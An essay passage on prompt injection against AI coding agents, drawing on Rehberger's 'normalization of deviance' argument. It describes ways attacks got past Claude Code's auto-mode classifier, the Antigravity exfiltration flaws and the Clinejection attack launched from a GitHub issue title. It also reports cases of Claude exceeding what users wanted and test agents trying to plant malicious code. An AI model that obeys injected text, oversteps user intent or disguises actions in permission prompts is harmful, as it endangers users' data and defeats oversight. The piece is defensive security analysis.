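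In 2023, Rehberger said that a model set to supervise another "suffers from the same problems." Nasr and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about detectors, though they still thought them useful against unsophisticated attacks. Auto mode's classifier is better placed than the detectors they broke because it never reads the hostile text, but an attacker who controls the agent still influences the tool calls it does read.

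The classifier also makes mistakes without any attacker. In Anthropic's early tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it saw the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The quick first stage alone missed 1.8% of those attempts, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system. Anthropic accepted more misses so that people would use the agent. It later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which reduced the success rate of Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%.

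According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger reported in August 2026 that one attack broke auto mode on Opus 5 in three of five runs, and that two versions of another broke it in three of five and four of five. Such small samples can't establish a general success rate, as Rehberger noted. His results don't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, since the 72 scenarios didn't include his attacks.

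The only source for Anthropic's reply is Rehberger's post, which Crosley summarized. Anthropic reportedly closed the report as "Informative," called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary was operating-system isolation combined with network traffic controls. This fits what the company has said publicly. When it introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments because the classifier might still allow some risky actions. On September 1 it narrowed what auto mode approves without asking the user, though its release notes don't mention Rehberger's attack.

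A fair objection to counting this case in Rehberger's favor is that Claude never followed malicious instructions, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense. A reader made this point to Willison, who agreed and preferred the term "confused environment attack," meaning that the agent's surroundings caused the harm. On that reading, the test is not evidence that injected instructions can defeat Opus 5 in auto mode. It still supports Rehberger's advice to isolate agents, because a sandbox limits the damage whether or not anyone has injected an instruction.

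### Designs that assume the model will fail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components," a description quoted in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025), rather than trying to make them resist prompt injection. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) includes the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

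1. One model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes the plan as a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so the software marks it as untrusted.
4. Before sending, the software checks a policy. It sends the reminder if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise it can ask the user.

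Hidden text in the email might still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. Willison's 2023 design had the two models but lacked the tracking in step 3, so the reminder would have gone to the attacker. CaMeL catches the switch by checking where the address came from, however convincing the email was.

This gives a kind of guarantee that no trained model offers. An email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email, and data can't go anywhere the policy forbids. The guarantee depends on the software being correct and the policy being sensible. It doesn't cover the accuracy of the second model's output, so a hostile email could still make a summary wrong. DeepMind's researchers themselves wrote that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved."

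Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the user faces a stream of approval requests and becomes inattentive, as Anthropic measured in its testers. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a purpose-built language because Python programs are hard to analyze in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together, where an injection can spread from one to the next, and reports a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness on a standard set of agent tasks.

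CaMeL can also work alongside a sandbox. A sandbox that allows email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one that carries stolen data, but CaMeL can if it has tracked the data and has a policy on who may receive it.

The greatest drawback is probably lost flexibility. A planner that never reads outside material can't take its assignment from a GitHub issue, the way Google's Jules does when someone tags one, and can't easily change course because of something it finds halfway through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Willison reviewed in June 2025, includes CaMeL's approach among six recommended designs but still calls it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" with current models.

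CaMeL mostly applies Rehberger's advice. The model can still be fooled, but the controls are in ordinary code downstream, where he has said since 2023 that they belong. CaMeL does, however, narrow his claim that prompt injection has no reliable fix. When software can plan a task from the user's request alone, CaMeL comes close to the protection that parameterized queries give databases. His claim still holds for the models themselves and for agents that must read untrusted text to decide what to do next.

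## What does he mean by the normalization of deviance, and does the comparison hold?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which he published on Embrace The Red on December 4, 2025, Rehberger considered why companies sell agents with flaws that researchers have already reported to them. He borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent about ten years studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

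### What Vaughan found at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

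O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared their decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan began with the same assumption because she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, but she changed her mind after reading NASA's own records, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

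One of her examples is the commission's misreading of the word "waive." After extensive O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. The commission took "waive" to mean "ignore," but the manager was following procedure. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and that the rules allowed an exception.

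Engineers came to accept the risk gradually, over many flights. When they found unexpected O-ring damage, they first treated it as a possible danger. They then analyzed it, decided how much damage the joint could tolerate, and declared the remaining risk acceptable. When the next shuttle came home safely, the flight seemed to confirm their analysis, and the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage later. Vaughan calls this "an incremental descent into poor judgment."

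The warnings were hard to interpret. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that a fix had worked. Some damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage became frequent, people stopped finding it alarming. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves called the boosters an acceptable risk in their earlier written assessments. NASA did halt flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget and schedule left little room to stop for an ambiguous one. Safety reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, and a technical argument that took a day at the lowest level was cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top.

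In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces the same pattern in the 2003 loss of Columbia, after years in which NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank. In both cases, people inside NASA regarded as normal what outsiders later saw as an obvious departure from safe practice. Her theory is about mistakes made by people who believed they were doing their jobs properly.

### Rehberger's version

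Rehberger points out that companies let unreliable model output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so companies relax or drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time." They come to confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

He distinguishes accidents from attacks. An agent can wipe a production database through an ordinary mistake, or an attacker can hijack it to steal data. A company can learn something from a thousand uneventful runs about how often its agent makes mistakes on similar work, but very little about what will happen once somebody has a reason to attack it. On this point the shuttle comparison understates his case, because the O-ring failures involved no attacker choosing when they would happen.

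He blames competition for much of the drift. Companies in a hurry take shortcuts they intend to be temporary, and the shortcuts become standard practice. He made a simpler version of this complaint on Embrace the Red in 2023, under the heading "Ship fast, and break things." He wrote that companies were adding plug-ins and other AI features with hardly any defenses available, and that the industry was running up a security debt. The later essay explains why companies might never address that debt: each month without a disaster makes doing so seem less urgent.

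He gives examples from five companies. Microsoft was adding agents to Windows while its documentation warned that hostile content could make the agents leak data or install malware. OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can act on web pages, and its security chief said at the time that prompt injection remained unsolved. Anthropic let Claude create files and run code, and advised users to watch for unexpected use of their data. Google listed known ways of hijacking its new coding tool, Antigravity. The warning about Windsurf, a smaller maker of coding tools, came from Rehberger himself.

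He accepts that many low-stakes uses of agents are fine today and that high-stakes ones are possible with proper controls, and he doesn't conclude that companies should stop building agents.

### The Antigravity case

Google released Antigravity on November 18, 2025. It was based on Windsurf's code, which Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf that May, so he checked Antigravity for them. He found them, and a week after the launch he described five problems on Embrace The Red.

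By default, the model decided which terminal commands were safe to run without the user's approval. It also followed instructions written in invisible characters, as other products built on Gemini did. Antigravity had no approval step for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside services such as a company's task tracker. The other two problems, both inherited from Windsurf, let injected text leak a developer's secrets through either a tool that reads web pages or an image address. Rehberger considered these fairly simple to fix. He guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

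After the first reports, Google published a page of "known issues." Google acknowledged there that injected text could make the agent leak files or run commands, and that although the agent was cautious with sensitive files, "there's no enforcement." *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) reports that Google would not reward researchers for reporting these problems again, but was working on fixes.

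The page soon affected how Google handled other reports. *Forced Descent* (2025), by the AI security company Mindgard, reproduces the company's correspondence with Google about a different flaw, which let a hostile project install code that ran every time Antigravity started. Mindgard reported the flaw on November 19. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to the known issues. Mindgard objected that its attack worked even with automatic commands switched off, a situation Google's page asked researchers to report. Google reopened the report the same day. On November 25 Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the page's description of data theft to cover leaks "by other means," and it published its findings. Google then told Mindgard that it had filed a bug with the product team.

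Google has since made some fixes. Antigravity apparently had an approval step for MCP tools by April 2026, because a user complained in a post titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum that the prompt was failing to appear. Google also added a sandbox for terminal commands, but it was off by default and at first worked only on Macs, according to DeepakNess, a developer who tried it and found it so annoying that he turned it off again. CyberScoop reported that Google had patched a separate flaw, found by Pillar Security, that let an attacker run code. In July, Antigravity's command-line version began to pause by default before changing a file so the user could review the edit, according to the release notes in *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.0*.

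The image leak was still open on June 17, 2026, when *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed that a hostile web page could use it to steal a key from Antigravity. The agent asked for permission, but it described the step as creating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination. Rehberger had demonstrated the same kind of leak on Bing Chat three years earlier.

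### Drift or a deliberate trade?

The engineers and managers Vaughan studied believed that it was safe to fly. A company that warns of data theft and ships anyway looks more like the presidential commission's picture of NASA, which knowingly took a gamble to keep to its schedule. Vaughan rejected that account. The difference affects the remedy, because people who have stopped noticing a danger need somebody independent to point it out, but doing so won't change much if they have already weighed the danger and accepted it, perhaps because customers would bear most of the losses. In that case they need a different incentive.

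But publishing a warning doesn't prove that a company has weighed the danger. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage too. Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle, and even "catastrophe" had become an official category covering more than 700 components. Staff had used these words so often that they had lost their force. Google's known-issues page could have a similar effect, since it gave staff a reason to close Mindgard's report within two days. The page's widened wording also resembles NASA's expanding idea of tolerable damage, although Google may only have been correcting an incomplete description. NASA at least based its waivers on engineering analysis, however mistaken, while Google's page listed the dangers without estimating how likely they were.

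The theory probably fits users better than vendors. People who open a project in Antigravity see a warning that the agent may take unsafe actions, and must say whether they trust the project's authors. Mindgard found that the agent never finishes loading if they say no, so everyone who wants to use the product has to say yes. People who do this every day without losing anything have little reason to keep treating the question as a warning. Willison has described the same habit in himself. He runs coding agents with nearly unlimited access and thinks "oh, it's fine" each time his computer comes to no harm.

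The comparison is weakest on what standard the industry is departing from. NASA's engineers had expectations for how the O-rings should perform, and they recorded each exception. No agreed limit exists for how often an attacker may hijack an agent. Rehberger takes his standard from ordinary software security, where a program has to check untrusted input before acting on it. That is a good standard, but most agents have never met it, as his own complaint from 2023 shows. "Normalization" describes the habit of living with the problem well enough, but much of the industry didn't drift away from the standard, because it never followed it.

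Individual products can still drift from their own earlier rules, and approval prompts are an obvious example. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most plans in August 2026. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor, another coding tool, already had an automatic reviewer as its default in June and described it as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary. Companies that once had a person approve each action now let a model do it, which is close to what Rehberger predicted.

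Anthropic, however, based its decision on a test rather than on "it worked last time." It had given people and auto mode commands that it knew to be dangerous, and auto mode stopped far more of them. NASA also had data behind each decision, but data can only justify a decision if it could have revealed the failure in question. NASA relied heavily on flights that had returned safely, none of which had launched in such cold. Anthropic looked for failures, so the change was a reasonable response to evidence that human approval works badly.

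The risk of drift comes from where people run auto mode. Anthropic has advised using it in isolated environments, but a default setting reaches many people who will never set up a sandbox. If they run auto mode on their everyday computers for a year and nothing happens, that advice may start to seem overcautious. The industry isn't drifting in only one direction, though. In July, Google added a review step to its command-line tool.

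### Has anyone been harmed?

Willison recommended the essay six days after it appeared. He had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing cases of economic harm, and thought Rehberger had addressed the question directly. In January 2026, on the podcast *Oxide and Friends*, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The worst version would be a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) admitted that he had been making some version of this prediction every six months and had been wrong every time.

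The closest thing to it came within weeks. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had set up an AI assistant to sort the issues filed on its public code repository. The assistant ran on Claude and started whenever anyone opened an issue. It also had permission to run commands, which The Hacker News (2026) described as excessive for the job. An outsider could therefore put instructions in an issue's title, have the assistant carry them out, and then use other weaknesses in Cline's build system to reach the credentials for publishing its software.

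The security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about this on January 1 and got no response, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. He published his findings on February 9. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that eight days later an unknown attacker who had exploited the flaw released an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without agreeing to it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

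The damage was small. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan explains that OpenClaw is legitimate open-source software, that the release contained no malicious code, and that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. But the attacker could have installed something harmful instead. All three links in Rehberger's kill chain were present: injected text, an assistant with more authority than it needed, and no approval before it acted. Limiting the assistant to reading and labeling issues would have prevented the attack.

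The Cline attack also shows that a near miss can be read in two ways. A company could take it as proof that one line of text can compromise thousands of machines, or as evidence that even a successful attack gets cleaned up in an afternoon. NASA's engineers faced a similar choice each time a shuttle came back with a scorched O-ring.

Other events in 2026 were worrying but did no known harm. In July, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, which could then spread them further. Willison noted that after 144 days Microsoft still had no mitigation for the whole class of attack. This was only a demonstration, but a worm would need the same self-copying mechanism. Also in July, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given them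 internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It knew of no resulting harm. Nobody had hijacked the agents, so the case belongs with the accidents Rehberger describes.

Public reports probably undercount thefts, since thefts may not show up in a company's logs. But a disaster on the scale Willison predicted would be hard to miss, and none was publicly known by early December 2026. In August he still stood by the prediction, and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year."
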